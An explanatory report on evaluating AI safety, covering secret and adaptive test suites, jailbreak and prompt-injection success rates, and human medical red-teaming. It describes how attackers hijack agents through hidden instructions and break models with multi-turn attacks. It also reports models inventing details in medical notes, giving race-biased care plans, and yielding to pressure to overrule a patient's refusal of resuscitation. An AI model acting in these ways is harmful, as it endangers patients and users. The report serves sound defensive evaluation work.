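Keeping a suite secret also hides its mistakes. OpenAI's reviewers could read the problems in a coding test, which let them find serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 they examined. A private suite might be just as bad. If the outside pharmacists used an out-of-date maximum dose in their marking criteria, the chain could reject a safe model or release a dangerous one, and nobody else would know why. A company might also choose an easy test and use secrecy to avoid awkward questions.

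This is a serious objection to keeping everything secret, but only the live questions and close descriptions of them need to stay secret. The pharmacists can publish how they chose the topics, how many questions cover each one, how they ran the test and how often the grader agreed with human experts. A reader could then see that the suite has 80 questions about painkillers and none about weekly medicines. The developers would see this too, so the topic list should stay broad.

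*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), notes that developers, governments and independent researchers disclose information differently because their interests differ. Some variation is reasonable, since a government testing for bioweapons knowledge can't publish as much as a pharmacy chain can. But even that government can say how many experts checked the answers and how many times it ran the test.

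Publishing a small random sample of questions lets outsiders check the quality of the whole suite. Suppose the pharmacists publish 50 of their 600 questions, chosen at random, with the marking criteria, and other experts find no faults. The experts can then be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of all the questions are faulty, since the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked. They couldn't make this estimate if the pharmacists had picked the 50 themselves, because people tend to show their best work. The published questions, and any close variants, should then move to the development suite.

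After the release decision, the pharmacists can retire the whole suite and publish it, so that outsiders can check every question and run them on the model. To show that nobody has removed awkward questions, the pharmacists could publish a hash of the questions and marking criteria before the test. Anyone could later check whether the published files match the hash. The main drawback is that the pharmacists would have to write another 600 questions. These should cover some new situations, because developers will train later models on the retired questions.

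Some retired questions, such as detailed prompts about making a nerve agent, will remain too dangerous to publish. Independent experts can read these in confidence and publish their opinion of the test, including any disagreement with its authors. This is weaker than public scrutiny because readers have to trust the experts. But a score from a secret suite deserves much more weight if independent experts have read the suite than if only its authors have.

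## Adaptive suites: tests that change in response to the model

Even a well-made secret suite usually puts each question to the model once and marks the reply. Suppose one of the pharmacy's 600 questions comes from a customer who wants to take more of her sleeping tablets than the label allows. The model declines, suggests that she speak to a pharmacist, and passes. A real customer could write back, but the suite has no second message, so it doesn't test how the model would respond.

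### One message or several

People often get harmful information out of a model gradually. Anthropic, quoted by Ryan, warns that a model may handle the first message well and respond badly by the fifth. Its own test results fit this warning. In longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78% and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. All three had scored above 97% on single messages that showed clear risk, so those scores alone would have made the models look about equally safe. The two tests used different scenarios, so conversation length may not explain the whole drop in scores.

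In May 2026, Cisco, which sells software for protecting AI systems, published a larger comparison. It tested 15 closed models, which customers can use but not download, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received the same 2,006 single prompts. Cisco also ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations. Some of the attack success rates were:

| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
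|---|---|---|
| Five Claude models | 2.19% to 3.64% | 11.16% to 16.20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A buyer who looked only at single prompts would rank GPT-5.4 far ahead of Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. This reversal is odd because a tester who is free to choose can open a conversation with a single prompt that works, and so should do at least as well with several messages as with one. Cisco's conversations probably used different requests or approaches from its single prompts, in which case the two columns don't show the effect of allowing more time for the same attack.

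A test with several messages isn't adaptive if the tester writes them all in advance, because the model's replies can't change them. Cisco drew on the same bank of prompts for every model, which makes the comparison fair but limits how far an attack could exploit one model's weaknesses. Cisco concludes that protection has to come from outside the model. It sells that kind of product, but its figures don't depend on the conclusion. A preprint by Nasr and colleagues (October 2025), which Newsinfo's *98% защиты — это иллюзия* summarises, found that defences which hold up on fixed tests often fail once attackers can adjust to them.

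### The adaptive loop

An automated adaptive suite repeats a short cycle:

1. A person describes a harm and what would count as causing it.
2. A language model, the generator, writes an input.
3. The model under test, the target, replies.
4. A grader decides whether the reply is harmful, and perhaps how close it came.
5. The generator reads the reply and the grade, then writes the next input.

The cycle stops when the target gives a harmful reply or the generator runs out of attempts.

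*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of an adaptive suite. One language model wrote half a million questions for a DeepMind chatbot, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, flagged the offensive replies. About 3.7% of the questions drew an offensive reply, which produced 18,444 failures without anybody writing a question by hand.

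Up to this point the procedure was not adaptive, because the generator received no information about the chatbot's replies. The researchers then used the results to adapt the generator in three ways. They showed it examples of questions that had drawn offensive replies, trained it on those questions, or used reinforcement learning to reward it for drawing such replies. The generator trained with the most aggressive reinforcement learning drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word because it repeatedly exploited one weakness.

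A generator like that gives a safety team an alarming score but very little information. The developers could fix the one weakness and the success rate would collapse, even though every other weakness remained. Perez and colleagues expected this kind of problem and penalised the generator for straying too far from its original way of writing. A stronger penalty gave more varied questions that succeeded less often. Testers should therefore report how many different failures a generator found as well as how often it succeeded.

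### Simulated users

Perez and colleagues mostly tested opening questions, but many current suites have the generator play a character for a whole conversation. The pharmacy might describe a 70-year-old customer who has a sore knee and wants to buy ibuprofen, which is dangerous to combine with the blood thinners she takes. The description would list what she knows, what she will mention only if the model asks, and when she will give up. The grader then reads the whole conversation, because a warning in the second reply may make up for one missing from the first.

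Adaptive tests suit ordinary users as well as attackers, because the danger often lies in what a user leaves out, and a model can't get credit for asking about it when the test is a fixed question. For example, a simulated customer who wants to buy ibuprofen tells the model what other medicines she takes only if it asks. Otherwise, she buys the ibuprofen without mentioning them.

In December 2025, Anthropic released Bloom, an open-source framework for automated behavioural tests of this kind, with benchmarks for four behaviours, including sycophancy and sabotage. None was medical, so amaljithkuttamath built three medical tests with the same structure, described in *Three Behavioral Evals on Claude's Medical Safety*. One covered how specific the model gets about doses. The work also found that the model's disclaimers weakened as a conversation went on, which a one-question test would have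 missed. This is one practitioner's work, published on his own website, but it shows that a pharmacy chain could try the method without a research laboratory.

Simulated users are more useful the more closely they imitate real ones. Language models tend to write clearly and answer the question put to them, but a customer with a migraine may write unclearly or leave the question unanswered. The chain can check the imitation by mixing simulated conversations with real ones, where customers have agreed to this, and asking the counter assistants to pick out the simulations. It should also simulate customers whose requests are safe, because a model that treats anyone who asks three questions in a row as a likely attacker would do well against attackers but serve most of the chain's customers badly.

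### How many attempts

Attack success rate can mean the share of attempts that succeed, or the share of targets that are breached within a fixed number of attempts. These two rates can differ widely. In a competition that Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran to test whether hidden instructions could mislead AI agents, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. But the competition had 13 models and 41 scenarios, which made at most 533 combinations to attack, so there were on average at least 16 successes per combination.

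If each attempt independently has probability p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 2% chance per attempt, this is about 26% for 15 attempts and 87% for 100. One company could therefore report 2% and another 26% for models that are equally easy to break.

The Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December, publishes results for prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Under the formula, those figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also does private work for AI developers. It built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, but Nvidia's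 model came last on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have led to a flattering score.

The conversion is rough, because real attempts aren't independent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the 15 attacks as different from one another, so there is no reason to expect the same chance of success from each. Three simple cases, all starting with a 2% success rate on the first attempt, show how much this matters:

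| How the attempts behave | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Every attempt has the same 2% chance | 26% |
| One target in 50 always gives way and the rest never do | 2% |
| The tester learns, and the chance rises by half a point with each attempt | 57% |

Differences between targets always pull the average below the formula's prediction, because extra attempts are wasted on targets that would fall anyway and on those that never will. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes a test in which attackers tried to make an agent carry out five harmful tasks, such as running a malicious program. The average success rate was 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 would have been practically 100%. Some of the five tasks must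 have been much harder than others, and the average doesn't show which. An agent that can't be made to steal files but will send a harmless email to a stranger is safer than one with the opposite pattern.

An adaptive tester is worth the trouble because it can learn from earlier attempts. A generator that reads each refusal can drop approaches that failed and develop those that nearly worked. A poor generator may instead try 15 versions of the same bad idea, which is little more useful than trying it once.

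The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. A worried parent might rephrase a question twice. Someone collecting sedatives might try 50 times over a month, unless the chain notices and closes his account. The chain could report how often the parent succeeds within three attempts and how often the collector succeeds within 50, and separately test its rule for closing accounts.

### Effort measured in money

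An attacker may care more about cost than the number of attempts. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI security, estimates the cost of finding "universal jailbreaks", single attacks that make a model comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares four leading models under identical conditions. FAR.AI broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, and broke Grok in its weakest field for $24. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

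FAR.AI assembled its attacks from more than 60 published techniques. It tested each model against 1,000 random combinations and 500 guided by experts. Finding no successful attack in 1,000 random attempts is strong evidence that such attacks rarely work, but it doesn't show that none do. If one in 1,000 random combinations worked, a test of 1,000 would still have a 37% chance of missing them all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), and an attacker who tried 10,000 would almost certainly find one.

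Most of this testing was a search through prepared attacks, not an adaptive test. FAR.AI left out more expensive methods that adjust to the model during the attack. The two models that withstood the attacks therefore passed a minimum standard, and a tester who adapts might break them for less than $14,000. The comparison between the models is more reliable than any of the dollar figures, because the same tester used the same tools on all four.

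### The tester's ability

An attack success rate can be low because the model is safe or because the tester is weak. Suppose the pharmacy chain's simulated customer has not learned that two brands of cold remedy contain the same drug. The test will never include a question about taking them together, so the chain will record no failures on this danger.

CAISI's experiments show how much a test's result can depend on the attackers. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, but both tests used the same one, so the increase came from the new attacks.

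The red-teamers developed their attacks on a random selection of office tasks and measured the 81% on held-out tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target system.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, studied how the outcome of an attack depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target language models on 50 harmful requests, with up to 25 attempts at each. They first removed the attackers' own safety training, because an attacker that refuses to take part provides no information about the target. They measured general ability with MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

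More able attackers succeeded more often, almost in a straight line. For a given target, success depended on the gap between the attacker's ability and the target's:

logit(attack success rate) ≈ a + b × (attacker's ability − target's ability)

Here logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), the two ability scores are on the same logit scale, and a and b are fitted separately for each target. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the same change in the gap lowers the success rate less for an attacker well ahead of the target than for one level with it. If the gap moves against the attacker by enough to lower the right-hand side by 1, a success rate of 95% falls to about 87%, while one of 50% falls to about 27%.

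If this is right, a chain that tests a powerful new model with a small, cheap simulated customer will get a low attack success rate almost regardless of how safe the model is. Knowledge of people also seems to matter, since attackers' success correlated more strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology and health than with their scores in science and engineering.

How much a target's own ability protects it is less certain. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their ability would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies reports only a weak correlation between ability and resistance (R² = 0.097, so ability accounts for about a tenth of the variation) and credits the improvement in resistance to engineering work on safeguards. The two findings may differ because Davies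 discusses attacks that unlock many harmful requests at once, while Panfilov and colleagues had language models imitate human attackers one request at a time. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have had more safety training, so a correlation between ability and resistance can't separate the effect of ability from that of training. The finding about attackers is better supported, and testers can act on it by choosing a generator at least as capable as the target and naming it in their results.

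### Withholding a generator

Developers will want to use a good generator long before release, because every successful attack is an example of a mistake, and training on thousands of them can make the model safer. But training on these attacks makes the generator a development tool, even though it never writes the same conversation twice.

Suppose the pharmacy's simulated customer gets a harmful answer in 30% of cases. The developers train the model on those conversations, and the rate falls to 3%. The model may have learned to keep giving safe answers when customers persist, or it may have learned to recognise this customer, who always writes in full sentences and mentions her doctor. More conversations with the same generator won't show which it learned, because the simulated customer will have the same habits.

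The outside pharmacists should therefore build a second generator and keep it from the developers until release. As with a fresh set of questions, they run it on both the model from before the training and the finished model. If the second generator's success rate falls from 28% to 5%, most of the improvement carried over. If it falls only to 25%, the model mainly learned the first generator's patterns.

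The second generator has to differ substantially from the first. If both use the same language model with slightly different instructions, they will probably produce similar tests. Using a different model, with instructions written by people who haven't read the first set, makes new approaches more likely. Chen and colleagues likewise withheld the results of the automated audit, Petri, from the agents that did the tuning in their main experiment.

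Conversations from the withheld generator reveal more than a list of failed questions, because they show how each attack developed. The developers should therefore get only an overall rate, as with the held-out questions, and the same limits on reusing a suite apply. If they need to see a conversation to fix a serious fault, the pharmacists should build another generator for the next release.

### Comparing releases when the tester improves

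Testers improve over time, as models do. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an automated system that could find ways past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records the goal as complete in October, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. A release tested with the new system will face a harder test than its predecessor did, so its attack success rate could rise even if the safeguards have improved.

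Running both testers on both releases separates the two effects. The pharmacy's results might look like this:

| | Last year's tester | This year's tester |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20% | 45% |
| This year's model | 8% | 30% |

If the chain had published one figure each year, customers would have seen a rise from 20% to 30% and concluded that the model had become less safe, even though it improved within each column. To make this comparison, the chain needs to keep last year's model available and record the tester's instructions, underlying model and budget.

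Both testers should search for attacks afresh on each model, because replaying the attacks that worked last year would favour the new model. CAISI helped to analyse a red-teaming competition and found that attacks developed against more robust models tended to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. Old attacks can therefore show that a new model has kept its earlier protections, but not how well it would withstand someone looking for new weaknesses.

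When testers eventually break every model, the time or money an attack takes can replace the success rate as the measure. Davies reports that testers broke every system, but the time they needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Such figures also depend on the tester. If better tools halve the time an attack takes, an unchanged model that once took seven hours to break will take three and a half.

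The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted a system for rating jailbreaks by severity. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the rating depends on what an attacker gains over other tools available at the time, so a zero in 2026 may not mean the same as a zero in 2028. That makes sense for deciding which fault to fix first, but it is a poor way to track progress over several years.

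When deciding whether to release the model, the pharmacy should give most weight to the result of this year's tester on this year's model, because customers and attackers will have this year's tools. A 30% success rate may be too high for release, even though it is better than 45%.

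## Human red teams and the workflow, social and contextual harms they find

An automated generator can produce many different prompts requesting extra sleeping tablets, but someone first has to identify sleeping tablets as a danger. The counter assistant on the pharmacy's red team thought of queues without being told to, because she knew from her job that a warning in the last line of a reply goes unread when customers are waiting.

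### Harm outside the transcript

Some harms are obvious from the text of a reply alone, such as a recommended dose that would kill anyone. Others depend on circumstances outside the text. Workflow harm arises from how people use the output in a job. Social harm arises from relations between people or groups. Contextual harm depends on the reader's location, language, history or situation.

| Kind of harm | What the model tells the user | What goes wrong | When the same reply would do no harm |
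|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | "10 ml for children over six, 5 ml for younger ones" | An assistant copies the first figure onto the label for a four-year-old | If the assistant read the whole reply to the parent |
| Social | How soon a woman needs to take emergency contraception | Her husband reads the answer in the family's shared account | If she had her own account |
| Contextual | To take a diabetes tablet with breakfast | The customer is fasting for Ramadan, so he takes the tablet without eating and his blood sugar falls dangerously low | If he had asked a month later |

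The last column helps tell the kinds of harm apart and usually suggests a remedy. The chain can redesign the label form, offer private accounts, or have the model ask about fasting. Some cases belong under two headings. For example, a daughter interpreting for her mother at the counter may leave out the question about alcohol because it embarrasses them both. A leaflet in the mother's language and a few minutes alone with the pharmacist would both help.

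Nobody in these examples is attacking the model. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe how Microsoft tests for both attackers and ordinary users. They think harmful content is probably worse when a user comes across it by accident than when an attacker tricks the model into producing it. They complain that most safety research assumes an attacker.

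### Choosing testers and writing the brief

The pharmacy should choose testers for what they know. A security specialist may know many ways around a refusal but have never printed a dispensing label. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (Chang, Farah and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise with 80 participants in which every table had at least one medical and one computing expert. The medical experts supplied ethically difficult cases, and the computing experts knew how to word prompts to test the model's limits.

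An earlier exercise at Anthropic did not use that kind of selection. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attempts to draw harmful replies from language models. In a sample of these attempts, the most common targets were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Attempts to elicit unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because it is subtler than an insult. Anyone with ordinary social experience can recognise harms like these. But some workers also asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a working recipe from nonsense. Nobody attacked the models' ability to write code, even though their training data included code. Of the 115 workers who answered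 a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25.

The brief also affects what people find. Ganguli and colleagues gave workers an open brief, asking them to make the assistant "behave badly" and offering only a few example topics. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, gave 225 testers much more specific briefs. For each conversation, a program filled in a template that named the rule the model should break, how hard to push, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which group to target. Testers also had to commit to a topic of their own before they started. The researchers then compared the subjects of these conversations with those from two exercises with open briefs, including Anthropic's. The open briefs had not led to a wider range of subjects, because testers who could choose freely had clustered around subjects such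 as malicious requests and personal data.

That is a fair argument for some structure, though Weidinger and colleagues concede that experts may find it harder to use their knowledge when given such specific instructions. The pharmacy could assign topics on the first day and leave the rest of the fortnight unstructured. To find workflow harms, it could borrow the opening of a workshop that Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe in *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*. Each group asked a clinician to talk through her work and looked for tasks where a model might help before writing prompts. The organisers settled their threat model using a list of planning questions from *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* by Feffer and Sinha (2024). Feffer and Sinha also warn that treating red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater".

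### From free exploration to a confirmed finding

Testers exploring freely need time to follow hunches. The man who manages his mother's eleven prescriptions might start by asking which tablets she can take together. The model answers well, so he asks it to turn the list into a chart for the fridge, but it leaves out the note that one tablet is for Mondays only. He then tries a shorter list, or asks for a table, to see whether the note is still missing. Participants in the clinical workshop made similar small changes after each failure, because a fault that disappears when the user changes one word calls for a different response from one that persists however the request is worded.

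Testers should write down their goal before they start, as Ganguli and colleagues asked their workers to, and save the full conversation with the model version and settings. For workflow harm, they should also record what they would have done next. The transcript of the counter assistant's test shows a complete reply that includes a warning, but she recorded only in her note that she would have stopped reading before she reached it. Testers should also log conversations that went well. The clinical workshop collected mainly failures, so its organisers couldn't estimate how common failures were.

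Two people, ideally including one who knows the setting, then judge how severe each finding is. They consider how badly a person could be hurt, how many customers could encounter the fault, and whether anyone would catch it before it caused harm. A wrong dose on a label may get past everyone, whereas a pharmacist would probably notice a wrong dose in a draft she has to sign. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe guidelines on psychological harm that Microsoft was developing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. These give testers example scenarios, samples of acceptable and unacceptable replies, and the possible effects on users in order of severity.

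The two judges will often disagree, and a raw agreement rate flatters them. If each calls 80% of conversations harmless, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). A common correction is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so judges who agree on 85% score only 0.17 / 0.32 ≈ 0.53. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate 1,000 of the attacks again, and calculated a version of κ that included the original worker's rating. It came to 0.32 on a five-point scale, and to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. One tester's severity score is therefore a shaky basis for a decision.

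When two reviewers disagreed, Chang and colleagues used a third as a tie-breaker. This works well when the question has a right answer, such as a drug's maximum dose, but whether a reply about dementia is demeaning is harder to look up. In *STAR*, both raters had to write down their reasons, and if their ratings were two or more steps apart on a four-point scale, a third person read both arguments and wrote a separate judgment. The researchers kept all three ratings. Had they kept only the majority view, the objection of a carer who found the dementia reply demeaning could have been lost because two people who had never cared for anyone with dementia disagreed.

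A confirmed finding can then become a test item, but saving the prompt isn't always enough. The old grader would pass the counter assistant's reply again, so her item needs a new marking rule requiring the warning in the first line.

### What clinicians noticed

Chang and colleagues asked participants for realistic cases and ruled out artificial commands such as telling the model to be a racist doctor. The teams wrote 376 prompts, which the researchers ran on four versions of ChatGPT. Six reviewers with medical training judged 20.1% of the 1,504 replies inappropriate.

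Several of the failures would cause harm later in the workflow. One prompt asked for the billing codes in a dermatologist's note, which included a full skin examination. GPT-3.5 listed that examination under the code for Mohs surgery, a way of cutting out skin cancer layer by layer. A clerk who copied the code would have billed for an operation that nobody performed, and only someone who knows the codes would notice the error. Models also completed medical notes with invented details, without marking them as invented. A doctor knows that the next doctor may copy such a note forward. Chang and colleagues cite research, done before language models were writing any of the text, that traced 2.6% of diagnostic errors at two large medical centres to copying and pasting.

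Readers could catch other mistakes only by making a medical inference. For example, the model stated that a patient had never been pregnant, although her surgical history listed a C-section. When asked for references, a model might cite real papers that had nothing to do with the advice. Checking these references took reviewers time that a busy clinic might not have.

At a workshop that Balazadeh and colleagues organised in August 2024, 46 participants, 18 of them with clinical backgrounds, found 32 prompts that led to harmful replies. In one, GPT-4o played an orthopaedic surgeon whose patient had severe knee pain and pain shooting down the back of her leg, and it recommended a knee replacement. A clinician would suspect sciatica or an inflamed bursa (the fluid-filled cushion in front of the knee), and neither is a good reason to replace the joint. The model probably gave too much weight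 to the surgeon's speciality. This is a workflow fault as well as a medical one, because patients are referred to specialists before anyone is sure of the cause, and a surgeon who asks about surgical options needs to be told that surgery may be wrong.

In another prompt, a participant uploaded the same X-ray twice, labelled as before and after an operation, and GPT-4o described a significant improvement in the spine. Anyone could see that the images were identical, but the clinician thought to try this prompt because surgeons compare such images as part of their work.

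Both exercises used models that are long out of date, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. In the more recent *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians wrote 1,500 medical scenarios, and the researchers ran a random 690 on eleven models. GPT-5 graded the replies, then human reviewers checked 760 of them, including all the high-risk ones. Most corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain or drug interactions. GPT-5 had tended to overrate replies that sounded kind but left out a step the patient needed for safety, such as getting urgent help.

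The clinicians recognised the missing step because they knew what should happen next in the patient's care. The rankings deserve more caution because GPT-5, which came second of the eleven models, did the first round of grading, and everyone who wrote the study works for John Snow Labs, a healthcare AI company. A model could also have a high average and still fail badly on a scenario. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 out of 1 but scored zero on at least one.

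None of these three studies used an automated test generator to look for the same harms. Feier and colleagues come closest, but they compared people with a machine at grading replies, not at coming up with the scenarios.

### Who recognises a social harm

*STAR* examined whether people judge attacks on their own group differently than outsiders do. Testers tried to make a proprietary model produce hate speech or stereotypes about groups defined by race, gender or both. The raters included members of the targeted group and people outside it.

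For hate speech, members of the group judged that the model had broken the rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for outsiders. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference small enough to be chance. (For the two rules together, the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30% in the text and 39% in a table, so the separate figures are safer to use.) Group members more often objected when a conversation alluded to them indirectly or used a "positive" stereotype. In the pharmacy, for example, a reply might assure a woman with a Chinese name that she will have no trouble with a complicated dosing schedule. Outsiders seemed readier to excuse the model if it had added a disclaimer, but they were also more likely to fault it for letting a user's hateful remark pass.

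Testers who targeted their own group succeeded about as often as those who targeted someone else's, with no significant difference. Matching people to the targeted group helped when they judged the results, so a company that recruits diverse attackers but uses one uniform panel of judges would lose most of the benefit. Weidinger and colleagues didn't compare their human attackers with an automated one, though they suggest that others could use *STAR* as a baseline for that.

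Some social harms appear only when replies are compared, since each reply can look harmless on its own. The clinicians in Chang's exercise gave models cases that differed only in the patient's race, gender or name. The treatment plan after a fall included pain relief for White patients but not for Black patients. Advice on talking to White patients stressed empathy, while the advice for Black patients focused on documentation in case of a lawsuit. Testers need medical knowledge to notice that a plan lacks pain relief, and some knowledge of how hospitals have treated Black patients to think of checking.

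Microsoft's team used repetition in a similar way on a text-to-image model. They asked for scenes with "a secretary" and "a boss" without mentioning gender, generated 50 images for each prompt, and labelled the people by hand. A single picture of a male boss isn't evidence of bias, but 50 out of 50 would be. Bullwinkel and colleagues present this as a case study of gender bias but give no counts, so readers can't tell how large the bias was.

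Other social harms involve people who know each other. In Chang's exercise, a participant writing as a doctor asked GPT-4 for a letter telling a patient that he had brain cancer, to be left in the lobby of the patient's workplace. The model wrote it. Models said that private health information doesn't belong in a public place when asked directly, but they didn't apply this to a request that assumed the letter would be left in a lobby. In another test, GPT-3.5 played a cancer specialist whose 89-year-old patient had refused resuscitation. The patient's child demanded that the doctor overrule the refusal and threatened to sue, and the model agreed to suspend the patient's decision for the night. People who work on wards know that relatives often apply this kind of pressure and that the patient's decision is supposed to stand despite it.

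### Languages, places and people in distress

A reply's effect also depends on the state of the person reading it. Microsoft's testers played users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. They asked how a reply might come across to someone in that situation, and whether it made the testers themselves uncomfortable. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that only people can assess the full range of such conversations. Their years of experience give this opinion some weight, but their report describes testing that combines people with automated tools and does not compare the two.

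The same team tested a family of small Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The models' safety training was only in English, but their refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. However, all four languages have a lot of text online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testers elsewhere need to reconsider what counts as harm as well as translate the prompts. Gaikwad (2026) argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a list of harms reflects its writer's law, language and institutions, so someone from another setting is more likely to spot what it leaves out.

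*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to bring in that outside knowledge. It builds on a Google project in which 155 experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda wrote 8,091 questions to draw out harmful replies. The experts included health workers, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, who knew which rumours and prejudices circulated where they worked. The benchmark uses some of the questions they wrote in English. For each one, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for a good reply in that country, and two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and another that broke them. Google Translate then translated everything into ten African languages.

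The researchers gave the conversations to 15 models and asked whether the assistant had kept to the rules. The scores are F1, here out of 100. Some of the results were:

| Model acting as the filter | All in English | Conversation translated, rules in English | Both translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120B) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
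| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |

Fourteen of the 15 filters did worse outside English, and PolyGuard, the exception, started from a low score. If a company's filter works like those 14, a customer who writes in Yoruba has less protection than one who writes in English, and an English-only test would not show the difference.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the filters, because bad translation would also lower the scores. The researchers discarded poor translations using an automatic quality score, which left only 98 of 388 Igbo test items. Four volunteers helped set the cut-off by each checking 20 items in one language. The experts chose the subjects, but models wrote the conversations and so determined which replies counted as violations. A Nigerian nurse might object to some of the finished items. The researchers also didn't build a second version from questions invented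 by a model, so the study can't show how much the 155 experts added.

A pharmacy chain with many Yoruba-speaking customers could test its app more quickly by asking a few of them to write to it in their own words, mixing in English where they normally would, and having a Yoruba-speaking pharmacist read the replies. This would cover far fewer cases, but it would avoid losing meaning through translation.

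### The strain on testers

People who red-team a model have to read the harmful replies they find. In Anthropic's exercise, Ganguli and colleagues warned workers about the content in advance and let them choose topics they could tolerate. Reviewers, who read other people's attacks, saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They also had a shared chat channel for talking with one another and the researchers about work or anything else.

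After ten tasks, reviewers received an optional survey about their feelings. Those who answered generally reported few negative emotions, and some called the work fun. But reviewers who found the work upsetting might have left before the tenth task, so organisers who want to know about strain should also contact people who stop early.

In *STAR*, matching created a particular burden. Testers wrote hateful prompts about their own group, and members of that group then rated the conversations. The researchers built in rest and ways to opt out. Since matched attackers did no better than others, a company could reasonably spare people from writing attacks on themselves and ask for their help with judging, where their knowledge made a difference. (A real difference in attack success may still exist that the study was too small to detect.)

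The pharmacy's testers face less hate speech, but the nurse may have lost a patient to an overdose. The chain should ask her before assigning her the suicidal-customer scenario and let her decline the topic without giving a reason or losing pay. It should also offer her someone to talk to, whether or not she declines. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise want red teams to have mental health support and a way to step back.

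### Cost and uneven skill

Crowdworkers are fairly cheap. Most of Anthropic's earned $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations. At that rate, pay for all 38,961 conversations would have been roughly $58,000 to $74,000. Specialists cost more and have less time. The clinical workshop took 46 participants two hours each, about 92 hours in total, to find 32 failures. That is nearly three hours per failure, not counting the time to sort or confirm them, so a company can't repeat such an exercise after every change to the model.

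About 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers made some 80% of the attacks, and a statistical comparison showed that some workers were much more skilled than others. A few reused a template, asking for insults about one group after another, because they earned more by finishing more tasks. Weidinger and colleagues paid by the hour so that nobody had a reason to rush. The chain should also pay by the hour. If its three testers find nothing in a fortnight, the model may be safe, or the testers may have been tired, polite or unfamiliar with the ways customers misuse medicines. The chain can check the testers by planting a few known faults in the version they test and counting how many they find.

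Even talented testers miss some kinds of attack. Anthropic staff informally found that the models would produce offensive replies if asked to play a malevolent character, a kind of attack that did not appear in the crowdworkers' data.

### A failure found is not a failure rate

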